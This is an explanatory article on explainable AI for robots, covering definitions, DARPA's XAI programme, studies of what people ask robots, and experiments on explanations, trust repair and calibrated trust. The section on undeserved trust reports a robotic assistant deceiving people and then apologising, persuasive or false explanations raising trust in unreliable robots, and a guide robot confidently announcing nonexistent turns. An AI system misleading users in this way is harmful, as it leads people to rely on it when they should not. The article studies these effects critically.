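# Explainable AI in robotics: transparency, user trust, oversight and the correction of errors

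## What explainable AI is and what a robot has to explain

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI (unrelated to the company xAI), is a research field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Much of its work concerns programs that sort data or give advice, such as those that label medical scans or score loan applications. The problem is more awkward with robots and self-driving cars, because they carry out their decisions by moving, often near people.

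What counts as a good explanation depends on who is asking. Suppose a driverless shuttle carrying one passenger brakes hard and stops on a quiet street, with nothing visible in the road, and the car behind hits it at low speed. The passenger wants to know whether she is in danger and whether the shuttle will move off again. A remote operator, who supervises a dozen shuttles from a control room, has a few seconds to keep it stopped, send it on or take over the driving, so he most needs to know what the shuttle will do if he leaves it alone. The company's engineer, who can take days, wants to know which component and which input caused the stop, in enough detail to fix the problem, and whether the rest of the fleet has the same fault. An accident investigator, arriving weeks later, wants a record that nobody has been able to alter, showing what the sensors detected, which software version was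 running, what the operator's screen displayed and whether anyone could have prevented the collision.

An answer that satisfies one of these people may be useless to another. A message on the cabin screen about an obstacle ahead might be all the passenger needs, but the engineer learns almost nothing from it, and it is false if there was no obstacle. The engineer's sensor log would overwhelm the operator with detail.

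### Terms

Several terms in this field are easily confused. *Transparency* is the availability of information about how a system works and what it is doing. A manual, a status light and a downloadable log all add to it. An *interpretable model* is one that a person can follow directly, such as a decision tree with a dozen yes-or-no questions. Anyone can observe the inputs and outputs of a *black box*, but nobody can see directly why it produced a given output. Large neural networks are black boxes even when the developer publishes all of their billions of numerical weights, so a system can be quite transparent without being interpretable.

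*Explainability* is the looser notion that people can get a usable account of what the system does, by any means. Often this account is a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces for a model that was not designed to be understood. Some of these methods test the model from outside. They try many inputs, observe the outputs and infer a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha's account of research that the US military's research agency began funding in 2017, calls this approach "model induction". For the shuttle, an engineer might replay the recorded camera images, blanking out one patch at a time, and note which missing patch makes the software stop braking.

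A *faithful* explanation reports what actually caused the decision. If the cabin screen shows "pedestrian ahead" every time the shuttle brakes, the message will usually be right and passengers will probably like it, but it will be unfaithful when a wet patch of asphalt sets off the brakes. An explanation can therefore be convincing without being faithful. A *contrastive* explanation answers "why this and not that?", often by naming the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. For example, the shuttle would have driven on if the wet patch had been a metre further to the left.

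Official documents define these terms in other ways. DARPA, as Gunning and Aha report, defined explainable AI by its effect on the user, who should learn the system's rationale, its strengths and weaknesses, and have an idea of how it will behave in future. In the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, transparency covers what happened in the system, explainability covers how the system reached its decision, and interpretability covers why it did so and what the output means to the user. Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, usually treat interpretability as a property of the model itself. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats explainability as one part of transparency, along with traceability and telling people that they are dealing with a machine. A manufacturer's promise of a "transparent" robot therefore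 means different things depending on which document it refers to.

### The parts of a robot

A conventional self-driving vehicle or mobile robot runs several programs in a chain. Perception software turns signals from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A planner uses this list to choose the robot's next actions or path. A controller converts the path into commands to the motors, steering and brakes, many times a second. A simpler backup safety program often runs alongside the chain and can override the planner when a collision looks imminent.

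Any of four components could have stopped the shuttle. The perception system may have registered a reflection as a solid object. The planner may have received a correct list of objects, including a man on the pavement, and assigned too high a probability to his stepping into the road. The controller may have turned a command for gentle braking into a hard stop. Or the backup system may have activated even though the planner had a clear path.

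Newer robots replace much of this chain with a single learned *policy*, a rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does. In a *vision-language-action model*, the policy is a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements. It need not produce an intermediate list of objects that an engineer could check. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) classes most of these models as black boxes and states that a robot that cannot explain its decisions is harder to debug, trust and work beside.

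These models are now being tested in factories. In November 2026, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* announced Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model to date. Humanoid robots running it sorted loose metal brackets on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

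In the Mercedes robots, a reasoning model managed the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Hansen and Xu describe the same division of labour in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, where a reasoning model plans a task of several steps and then hands the movement over to a vision-language-action model. As the *Anatomy* survey notes, the instructions that a high-level planner passes to the level below are natural for people to read, and in a design called RT-H people can also correct the robot at that level, in words. The division helps with explanation only up to a point, because people still cannot see what happens between the instruction and the motion of the fingers.

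Some developers build a commentary into the model that controls the robot's movements. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a Google model that can write out a line of "thinking" before it acts. When asked to sort clothes by colour, it writes short steps, such as moving the gripper left to bring it nearer the clothes, and then turns each step into motion. The developers found that this improved progress on tasks with many steps. They also mention that people can inspect the written steps and predict what the robot will do next.

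*LM-X* (2026), from a humanoid robot company in Shanghai and a subsidiary of China Telecom, uses numerical signals instead of sentences. Its developers criticise most vision-language-action policies as "stimulus-to-action black boxes", which expose their actions but not the state behind them. Their own model estimates how far the task has progressed, forecasts the actions up to the next meaningful event, and measures how reliable its current movement command is. The progress estimate feeds the forecast and both feed the choice of movement, so the developers regard the explanation as part of control rather than a description added afterwards. This design gives reasonable grounds to hope that the signals are faithful, but it does not guarantee that they are, because a network can compute a progress estimate and pass it along while barely using it. A written trace can likewise accompany a movement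 that it did not cause.

### How a robot differs from a classifier

Many standard explanation methods were developed for classifiers, programs that take one input, such as a photograph, and return one label. A robot makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. If the planner revises the shuttle's path ten times a second, a ten-minute ride contains 6,000 decisions, and the one that matters may come well before the braking. If, half a minute earlier, the planner chose a lane where parked vans hid the pavement, an explanation of only the final decision would miss that choice.

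A robot's users may also have little time for an explanation. A radiologist can study a highlighted scan for as long as she likes, whereas the shuttle's operator has seconds and its passenger has less. A useful explanation therefore has to reach them before the event, through training or a display they have already learned to read, or after it is over. By then the robot may have injured someone, and a collision can't be reversed the way a wrong label on a photograph can be corrected. The danger also limits what an investigator can test. It is easy to change a photograph slightly and run a classifier again, but an engineer can move the shuttle's wet patch a metre to the left only in simulation, and the simulator may not reproduce the fault.

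Several programs can control a robot's actions, so explaining an action requires first finding out which program caused it. For example, the planner's log might correctly show that the plan was to continue at 40 kilometres an hour, but if the backup system did the braking, that log doesn't explain the stop. Identifying the program responsible requires logs from all of them on a common clock.

### From MYCIN to DARPA

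Programs were easier to explain when people wrote their rules. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections by applying several hundred if-then rules. When MYCIN requested information, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing HOW displayed the rules behind a conclusion. These explanations were faithful by construction because they showed the rules the program ran.

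MYCIN's explanations were not always enlightening. William Clancey, who built a teaching program on top of MYCIN, pointed to its rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule is sound because the drug stains growing teeth, but the rule doesn't mention teeth, so no trace could supply the reason. Gunning and Aha similarly criticize early symbolic systems in general. They write that summaries of the systems' inner workings didn't give users what they needed to understand them, and that the systems were too brittle for the real world. Learned models coped much better with real-world conditions but had no rules to display.

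DARPA's programme was the largest early attempt to address this. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) set the aim that users should "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. He listed six questions that a user of an opaque system cannot answer. Two of them, "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?", concern a single action. "When do you succeed?" and "When do you fail?" concern the system's limits. The other two, "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?", concern what the user should do.

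All six are questions that a user of the machine would ask. DARPA's target was the end user, such as an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a route and has to decide whether to use it again. The list has no equivalent of an accident investigator's question about who could have prevented the harm. It does include correction, but in the same briefing this is marked "perhaps" among the programme's aims and "extra credit" among the things to measure.

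The work began in May 2017 and was scheduled to run until 2021. Eleven teams developed explainable systems, and a twelfth, under the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory independently evaluated the work. The developers could choose between two kinds of problem. In "data analytics", an intelligence analyst decides which of the items a program has found in a large collection of images and video deserve attention. In "autonomy", an operator directs simulated vehicles such as drones, reads or watches an explanation of their behaviour after the mission, and decides which tasks to give them next. Five teams worked only on data analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both. In his briefing, Gunning asked the autonomy teams to explain high-level decisions that were meaningful to the user, and not low-level motor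 control. The two are much harder to separate in a vision-language-action model, where a single network handles both instructions and motor commands.

Gunning also presented accuracy and explainability as a trade-off, an assumption that advocates of interpretable models reject. DARPA's plan for evaluation was a more durable contribution. The agency wanted experiments with people, because no automatic score can establish whether an explanation helps anybody. The evaluators would compare users of an explainable system who received full, partial or no explanations, along with users of an ordinary system that offered none. They would measure how satisfied users were, how well they performed the task, whether their trust was appropriate, and how accurate their *mental model* was (the picture of how a system works that a person uses to predict what it will do).

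### What people ask robots

DARPA's six questions came from a programme manager, but for *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues asked members of the public. They recruited 100 people through the online platform Prolific and showed each a selection from 15 short videos and seven written reports of robots doing housework, such as folding laundry, cooking shrimp or feeding a cat. After each one, participants typed the questions they would want the robot to be able to answer and rated from 1 to 5 how important an answer was to them. One researcher sorted the 1,893 usable questions into 12 categories, and a second person who re-sorted a sample of 96 agreed on 79% of them.

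| Category | Share of questions | Example from the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" |
| Abilities | 12.6% | "Can you do that faster?" |
| Assessment of the task or of itself | 10.7% | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" |
| Why | 9.8% | "Why did you bump into the bed?" |
| State of the surroundings | 8.1% | "What items do we have to make a meal?" |
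| Time | 6.5% | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" |
| Sources of knowledge | 6.4% | "How does the robot know when the food is ready to be served?" |
| Mental state | 6.2% | "Did you enjoy the task?" |
| Potential problems | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |
| How it decided | 5.4% | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" |
| Future actions | 4.3% | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" |
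| Technical details | 2.7% | "How do you see the objects around you?" |

Research on explainable robots has concentrated on why-questions, which the survey *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) calls "probably the most difficult and the most important" kind. Here they made up a tenth of what people asked, and participants rated them second lowest in importance, at 3.58 on a five-point scale, just above questions about the robot's mental state. Questions about potential problems were fairly rare but rated highest, at 4.01. The gap is less than half a point and no category averaged below 3.5, so people do seem to care why a robot acts, but they seem to care somewhat more about what it will do when something goes wrong.

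Participants' questions varied with their experience of robots and with whether they read a written report or watched a video. The 76 participants who reported little experience with robots devoted 23% of their questions to details of what the robot had done, compared with 16% among the other 24, who asked more about potential problems and how the robot makes decisions. Such details accounted for 36% of the questions about written reports but only 16% of those about videos, where people could see the details. Wachowiak and colleagues compare the reader of a report to a supervisor who comes back when the work is over, and the viewer of a video to somebody working alongside the robot.

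Most of these questions call for a fact rather than a theory of the robot's reasoning, so the robot needs records to answer them. For example, it can state the temperature at which it cooked the food only if it recorded the temperature. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model answering for a robot without access to such records may make up an answer that reads as fluently as a true one.

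The dataset includes few failures. Its videos came from public demonstrations by robot developers, who naturally show tasks going well, and only a few of the written reports mentioned a failure. An earlier study from the same group at King's College London, *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), covers failures as well as successes. Its 186 participants watched 16 videos that ranged from successful help to errors and requests beyond the robot's abilities. In one, the robot fails to grasp a box and throws it off the table; in another, it drives between two people in conversation, who have to step back. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2024) lists the robot's possible responses: apologising, explaining why it had acted as it did, saying what was happening, announcing its next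 action, asking for help or carrying on without comment. Participants rated each option from 1 to 5. Explaining why was among the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except the one where the robot behaved normally and succeeded. The other responses suited a much narrower range of situations.

The two results are more compatible than they first appear. People want to know what else the robot can do and what would happen if it dropped something when it has folded the laundry successfully, but they want to know why when the box lands on the floor. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a study of robots whose programs represent beliefs and goals explicitly, likewise found that people want explanations when behaviour surprises them and prefer short ones.

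What people want explained also depends on what they saw the robot do. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup. The cup was slightly out of the robot's reach, but participants were not told this. The six versions of the scene differed in how the robot moved and whether it shook its head. In all six, participants thought the robot should explain itself, even when its movements strongly hinted at the reason. Those who saw it shake its head without moving its arm wanted to know why it had disobeyed, while those who saw the arm keep moving wanted to know what it was trying to do.

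These studies all record what people say they want after watching or reading about a robot on a screen. None put participants in the position of the shuttle's operator, who had seconds to act. People may also be poor judges of what would help them, since they can welcome an explanation that makes them no better at predicting what the robot will do.

### What explanations are for

People who build, study and regulate robots usually want explanations for one or more of four purposes: transparency, user trust, oversight, and finding and correcting errors. They disagree about which matters most and how to achieve it. Some want explanations to win users' trust, because they think people will not use a robot they distrust. Others argue that trust is worth having only where the robot deserves it, and that a good explanation should lower trust where it does not. Many engineers value explanations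 mainly for tracking down faults, while regulators and investigators want them for oversight, so that a responsible person can intervene at the time and answer for the outcome later. Other people doubt that explaining a black box is the right project at all. Some of them would build robots from interpretable models instead, and others would put the effort into testing, which they expect to protect passengers better than any explanation of why a shuttle stopped.

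## The view that explanations should win users' trust

People who think explanations should win users' trust start from the premise that a robot cannot help a hospital, a factory or a blind pedestrian if nobody uses it. They argue that someone who cannot tell why a robot acts as it does will avoid it or watch it too closely, even when it works well. Better engineering alone does not solve this problem, because new users cannot see it. An explanation gives them a reason to try the robot, so on this view explanation is a condition of adoption.

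The argument is common in industrial robotics. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, survey large learned models that can adapt to many tasks and robots, including vision-language-action models. They reviewed 125 publications on industrial robots to derive eleven requirements for using such models in industry, including "Explainability & Trust". Some of these publications describe explanations shown through a suitable interface as a key to the uptake of AI in industry. Others warn that workers who fear that a robot will fail may become less productive.

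Kube and colleagues then had a language model check the papers describing 324 robot models against 149 criteria. Only 22% of the models met any of the criteria for explainability and trust, and the average model met 1.7% of those criteria. The 22% figure may be too low, because the check was deliberately strict and missed about a fifth of the features that a human expert credited in three test papers. But it also overstates explainability, because 63 of the roughly 71 models it counts met a criterion on performance benchmarking and feedback about unfamiliar conditions, which is quite different from explaining an action.

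Researchers on social and care robots also link trust to adoption. In their review of 46 studies, *An Exploration of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ayoub, Kerr and Villing call trust essential to the adoption of social and service robots in fields such as education and healthcare. They add that people whose trust a robot has broken sometimes reject the technology altogether. Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, describe trust and communication as central barriers to the adoption of assistive robots. They study a robot guide dog. Only about 2% of blind and visually impaired people have access to a living guide dog, so it would be a real loss if people refused to follow a robot that worked.

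These are mostly researchers' judgements, and they do not come from counts of robots that people bought and then abandoned. Kube and colleagues also list other requirements, including safety, cost and speed, any of which could keep a robot out of a factory however good its explanations were. A 2021 analysis by Hancock and colleagues pooled 69 studies with 7,769 participants and found that robot performance was the strongest predictor of trust, according to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026). The adoption argument therefore works only if explanations add something that good performance does not. An experiment can test this by showing everyone the same performance and varying only the explanation.

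### How researchers measure trust

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, sort methods of measuring trust into three types. Researchers can ask people how much they trust the robot, watch what people do with it, or record bodily signals such as heart rate and eye movements. Bodily signals are hard to interpret, since a racing heart might mean distrust or just effort. Questionnaires are the most common because they are cheap and easy to repeat.

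Many trust questionnaires are based on a checklist for automated systems that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) adapts four items from it, including "The robot system is reliable" and "I have confidence in the robot system". Participants rate each item from 1 to 7, and the average is their trust score. Schaefer developed the Trust Perception Scale specifically for robots. It has 40 items and gives a score from 0 to 100%, and a 14-item version suits repeated use. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust separates trust in a robot's performance from moral trust, which covers qualities such as benevolence. This distinction is useful because a robot that drops a cup looks incompetent, while one that refuses to fetch it may look uncooperative.

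A single questionnaire at the end of a session misses changes in trust during it, so some experimenters interrupt the task to ask for a rating. Even repeated ratings depend on people noticing their own attitudes. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, gave people a second task to do while supervising a robot. Explanations affected trust in the early trials, but after several trials people who had received them trusted the robot no more than those who had not. These changes showed in people's behaviour but not in their survey answers.

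None of these questionnaires asks whether the robot deserves the score.

### How an explanation could raise trust

An explanation might raise trust by showing users that a robot is competent. Someone who watches a gripper fumble with a lid sees only the fumbling unless a display of the robot's plan shows that each movement is a step in a sequence. An explanation can also make the robot's intention clear. A robot that drives away from a person who has called it seems indifferent until the person learns that somebody else needed it more urgently.

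Explaining a movement beforehand can prevent surprise. Participants in the guide-dog study liked to hear about an obstacle and then how the robot would go round it. They said this prepared them for the turn, and that their trust grew when the robot did what it had announced. In this case, the explanation and the robot's performance raised trust together.

An explanation may help to repair trust after a failure or a refusal. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) compares explanations with apologies, denials and promises. Explanations supposedly work by informing people, denials by misinforming them, and promises by encouraging them to forget what happened. Real messages tend to combine these strategies. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists an explanation of the cause as one of six possible parts of an apology, along with regret, an offer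 of repair and a request for forgiveness. An experiment in which the robot apologises and explains in the same message cannot show which part affected trust.

### Explanations while the robot works

The best-known experiment on the subject held the robot's performance constant. Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, taught a robot to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps, from 64 human demonstrations recorded with a force-sensing glove. The robot's software combined a symbolic planner, which had learned which sequences of actions (such as grasp, push, twist and pull) open a bottle, with a haptic model, which used the forces on the gripper to predict what a human demonstrator would do next. Over 31 attempts at each of five bottles, the combination did significantly better than either part alone. Neither part was better overall, but the haptic model did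 better than the planner on the bottle with the most complex lock, which the robot had to pinch at the right points.

The researchers then randomly assigned 150 people to five groups. Everyone watched the robot open a bottle once and fail to open it once. One group saw only the video. Three others also saw a live display of the planner's steps, of the forces on the gripper, or of both, and the last group read a short summary at the end of why the robot had succeeded or failed. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. They then watched new attempts without any explanation and picked the robot's next action from eight options. These are the averages that Edmonds and colleagues report:

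| Explanation shown with the video | Trust rating (0–100) | Next actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48% |
| Planned steps and forces | 82.6 | 64% |
| Planned steps only | 81.9 | 64% |
| Forces only | 75.7 | 54% |
| Written summary | 70.1 | 59% |

Showing the planned steps raised trust by about ten points. Adding the forces to that display made almost no difference, and showing the forces alone did not raise trust significantly, even though the robot needed them most for the hardest lock. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that force readings are tedious to follow, while a plan unfolding step by step gives the impression of an agent making rational decisions. They recommend that developers build in components that win trust as well as components that perform well. A developer who built in only the components that win trust would show users the plan but leave out the force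 component needed to open the difficult bottle.

People who read the written summary predicted the robot's actions significantly better than those who saw only the video, but they did not trust the robot more. The researchers had treated prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust, reasoning that people trust what they can predict. This result is a reason to treat the two separately, since people can also predict that a robot is about to fail.

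Young and colleagues studied spoken explanations from a four-legged guide robot as 12 people walked behind it along an indoor hallway with chairs and pedestrians. Two participants were blind or visually impaired, and ten were sighted and wore eye masks. Every few seconds, a language model turned the robot's data into a spoken phrase of at most eight words. In one condition, the model received only the detected obstacles. In another, it also received the planned route. In the third, it received the route and a longer history of camera frames, and the robot spoke every two seconds instead of every three. Each participant made six runs and, after each run, answered 14 items on trust and seven on the quality of the explanations.

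Satisfaction with the explanations and trust in the robot correlated at 0.949, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Young and colleagues take this as a sign that better explanations are critical to trust, but a correlation between two ratings can't show that. Each participant gave both ratings on the same five-point scale, minutes after the walk, so anything that made the walk pleasant or unpleasant would have affected both. Some participants had minor collisions with walls and support beams that the robot's detector did not recognise, and they might well have lowered all their ratings as a result. Trust could also have increased satisfaction, since people who already feel safe with a robot may be more inclined to like its explanations. The questionnaires also overlap, because the trust items include whether the robot communicates well and gives appropriate information. A correlation this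 high suggests that the two sets of questions captured largely the same impression.

The comparison between conditions is better evidence about cause, because the researchers controlled which explanations people heard, but it is also much weaker. Trust averaged 3.81 out of 5 when the robot described obstacles and route every three seconds, and 3.49 when it spoke every two seconds. That difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The difference in satisfaction remained significant, so people probably do prefer the robot to talk less, although the two blind or visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded. The study had no condition in which the robot guided people in silence, so it cannot show whether explaining raised trust at all.

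### After a failure or a refusal

Explanations may matter more once something has gone wrong. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate for about 20 minutes. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help and stayed away for 30 seconds. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy." The other half read that the robot could not come right now because it first had to help someone evacuate the building. The game paused nine times for players to rate their trust in the robot from 1 to 10.

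| Point in the game | "I'm busy" | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Giving a reason did little to reduce the initial loss of trust. The benefit appeared over the following minutes, as the robot resumed helping both groups in exactly the same way. By the end, players who knew the reason had almost returned to their earlier level of trust, while the others had recovered only about half of what they had lost. Webb and colleagues suggest that the immediate emotional reaction to a rejection is separate from the later judgement of it.

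The longer questionnaire that participants completed before and after the game gives weaker support for explanation. Scores out of 100 fell by 6.35 points among players who read "I'm busy" and by 5.79 among those who received a reason. Webb and colleagues point out that only the first fall was statistically significant, but that does not show that the groups differ, and the two falls were nearly the same size. "I'm busy" is also curt, so part of the advantage of giving a reason may have come from courtesy. Because players had to use the robot for some fires, the game could not show whether those who distrusted it would have stopped calling it.

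Other experiments raise the question of how much the content of an explanation matters. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people assemble tangram puzzles with a robot arm that sometimes froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. After some of these failures, the robot carried on in silence. After others, it apologised vaguely that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to make any fixes. After the rest, it apologised, named the fault and, if a piece was misplaced or not gripped, corrected the mistake.

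After a misplaced piece or a failed grip, people trusted the robot more if it had admitted the problem. Naming the fault and fixing it did not raise trust significantly more than a vague admission did. After a freeze, none of the robot's reactions made a difference to trust. The study could have missed a modest advantage for the specific explanation. Earlier work by LeMasurier and colleagues, which Tabatabaei and colleagues review, found detailed explanations more effective than general acknowledgements. Still, much of the apparent effect of an explanation may come from acknowledging the problem at all.

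A robot can regain some trust by apologising, without explaining why it failed. In a laboratory study of construction tasks with 30 participants, Naderi and colleagues had a four-legged robot show a sad face after a failure, apologise and ask for a second chance. Participants regained 44% of the trust they had lost when the robot's task was delivery, and 38% when it was gathering information. The gains came mostly from questions about interaction and communication, and less from questions about competence.

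According to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Esterwood and Robert found that no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness after three violations. Tabatabaei and colleagues review work by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its failure.

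### Trust in a robot that does not deserve it

The main objection to this approach is that explanations can persuade users to trust an unreliable robot. In the bottle experiment, all five groups watched the same success and the same failure, so differences in the robot's performance cannot explain the ten-point rise in trust. If trust is the goal, a display that raises trust by the same amount for a worse robot is just as successful.

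Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, show how much people's trust in a robot can differ from its competence, though their robot used body language and gave no explanations. Eighty students took turns with a robotic dog to search an outdoor area for coded cubes. The dog found useful cubes for some students and mostly failed for others. It also either ignored them or followed them around, dancing when they succeeded and hanging its head when they did not. Afterwards the dog recommended answers to nine reasoning puzzles, and five of its answers were wrong.

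Students who had worked with the attentive but incompetent dog trusted it about as much as students who had worked with a competent one, and they copied its wrong answers about as often. The experimenters had told everyone that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes. One student explained that the dog "made me feel that I could count on it". Manor and colleagues suggest that a warehouse robot arm could lean, gaze and gesture cheerfully to keep a worker's trust despite occasional errors, but those errors give the worker some reason to watch the arm.

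Explanations in words can mislead in the same way. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot strayed from its instructions and then explained why. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. Ayoub and colleagues describe a driving study in which a robotic assistant deceived people and then apologised. The most effective apology did not acknowledge the deception. They also report research in which taking responsibility worked better than denial, so dishonesty is not always more effective. But nothing stops a developer who tests several messages and keeps whichever scores highest on a trust questionnaire from choosing a false one. In the guide-dog study, both participants who were blind or visually impaired said that the robot's definite tone made them feel secure, even though it sometimes announced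 turns that did not exist.

Defenders reply that unwarranted distrust also does harm. Naderi and colleagues note that construction workers who trust a robot too little fail to use its capabilities, while those who trust it too much may cause accidents. A blind person who refuses a dependable guide robot may have to stay at home or take a riskier route. The firefighting game supports this reply, because the robot had not malfunctioned. It had put an evacuation ahead of a fire, and a player who read that as disloyalty was mistaken. The reason it gave was true, and the trust it helped to restore was deserved. The puzzle robot that admitted its errors may also deserve trust, since a machine that can detect its own failures is more useful than one that cannot.

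This reply succeeds, but it means that trust can't be the measure of a good explanation. It justifies raising trust only where the robot is reliable, so an honest explanation of an unreliable robot should lower trust. Webb and colleagues already allow for this when they say that a team in an emergency may need only enough trust to keep working together, and that trying to restore trust fully risks producing too much. Their argument justifies calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the robot's reliability.

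## The view that explanations should match trust to reliability

The aim of matching trust to reliability is older than research on explainable AI. It comes from people who studied autopilots, alarms and factory controllers and saw operators get into trouble by trusting machines too much or too little. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called these failures *misuse*, which is overreliance on automation, and *disuse*, which is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Misuse can lead people to monitor automation poorly or make biased decisions.

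Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse of automation to false alarms, which are common when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a shuttle's obstacle alarm catches every real obstacle but also sounds on 2% of clear stretches of road. If one stretch in 1,000 has an obstacle, about 20 of every 21 alarms will be false, and an operator who learns to ignore them is reacting sensibly to a bad design.

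Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), connected trust to both overreliance on automation and underuse of it. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See's advice to designers was "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." By this standard, a good explanation lowers trust when the robot is likely to fail.

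### Trust, reliance and how to measure a match

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and the two do not always match. A driver may trust an autopilot but steer by hand because switching it on takes too much effort. An overworked operator may accept a plan she doubts. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people obeyed irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it less reliable and less trustworthy. Yet according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow the machine's advice.

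Lee and See call the match between trust and a machine's capabilities *calibration*. Trust can match capabilities on average and still be of little use, so they add two finer measures. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes. In an example from Pagliarani and colleagues, a user with poor resolution trusts a robot equally whether it grasps objects successfully 60% or 90% of the time. *Specificity* is whether the user trusts the right function at the right moment. A user with poor specificity sees a robot grasp objects reliably and assumes that it will also hand them over safely.

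Pagliarani and colleagues propose measuring how well users' trust matches a robot's reliability by asking them to estimate limits such as its success rate or sensing range, then comparing the estimates with measured values. They would report overestimates and underestimates separately, since overestimating a robot can lead to being hit by it, while underestimating it only means missing out on its help. In the same sessions, they would record how often people override the robot, avoid it needlessly or pull away from it.

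### Why average trust is misleading

In a hypothetical case, a robot makes 100 decisions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a user accepts or rejects each one. *Overreliance* is the share of wrong decisions that the user accepts, and *underreliance* is the share of right decisions that the user rejects.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 | 76 |
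| Wrong decisions accepted (of 20) | 18 | 19 | 6 |
| Underreliance | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Overreliance | 90% | 95% | 30% |
| All decisions accepted (of 100) | 90 | 95 | 82 |
| Correct responses by the user (of 100) | 74 | 77 | 90 |

Without an explanation, the user accepts 90% of the robot's right decisions and 90% of its wrong ones, so her acceptance doesn't depend on whether the robot is right. The persuasive explanation raises both acceptance rates to 95%. Only the informative explanation helps her tell right decisions from wrong ones.

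If a user's scores on a trust questionnaire rise with her overall acceptance rate, trust will be highest with the persuasive explanation and lowest with the informative one. A developer who picks the explanation with the highest average trust will therefore pick the one that leads users to accept 19 of the 20 wrong decisions. Matching average trust to the robot's reliability doesn't solve the problem either. A user who accepted 82 decisions at random would have the same acceptance rate as the well-informed user, but she would accept about 16 wrong decisions instead of six.

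Even the number of correct responses makes the persuasive explanation look better than it is. With that explanation, the number rises from 74 to 77 because the robot is usually right, and a user who accepted every decision would score 80. But if accepting a wrong decision does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total harm is 188 units without an explanation, 194 with the persuasive one and 64 with the informative one.

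### What the explanation has to contain

An explanation can reduce overreliance without increasing underreliance only if it differs noticeably to the user between right and wrong decisions. The message "Stopping for your safety" does not meet this condition, because the shuttle could display it every time it brakes.

Users need to know how confident the robot is in a particular decision, and a single number may not be enough. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied software that classifies skin lesions, which raises the same problem although it is not a robot. In one case, the software's melanoma score was 98 out of 100, which looks decisive, but its reliability score, which measures how closely a case resembles the training data, was only 11.

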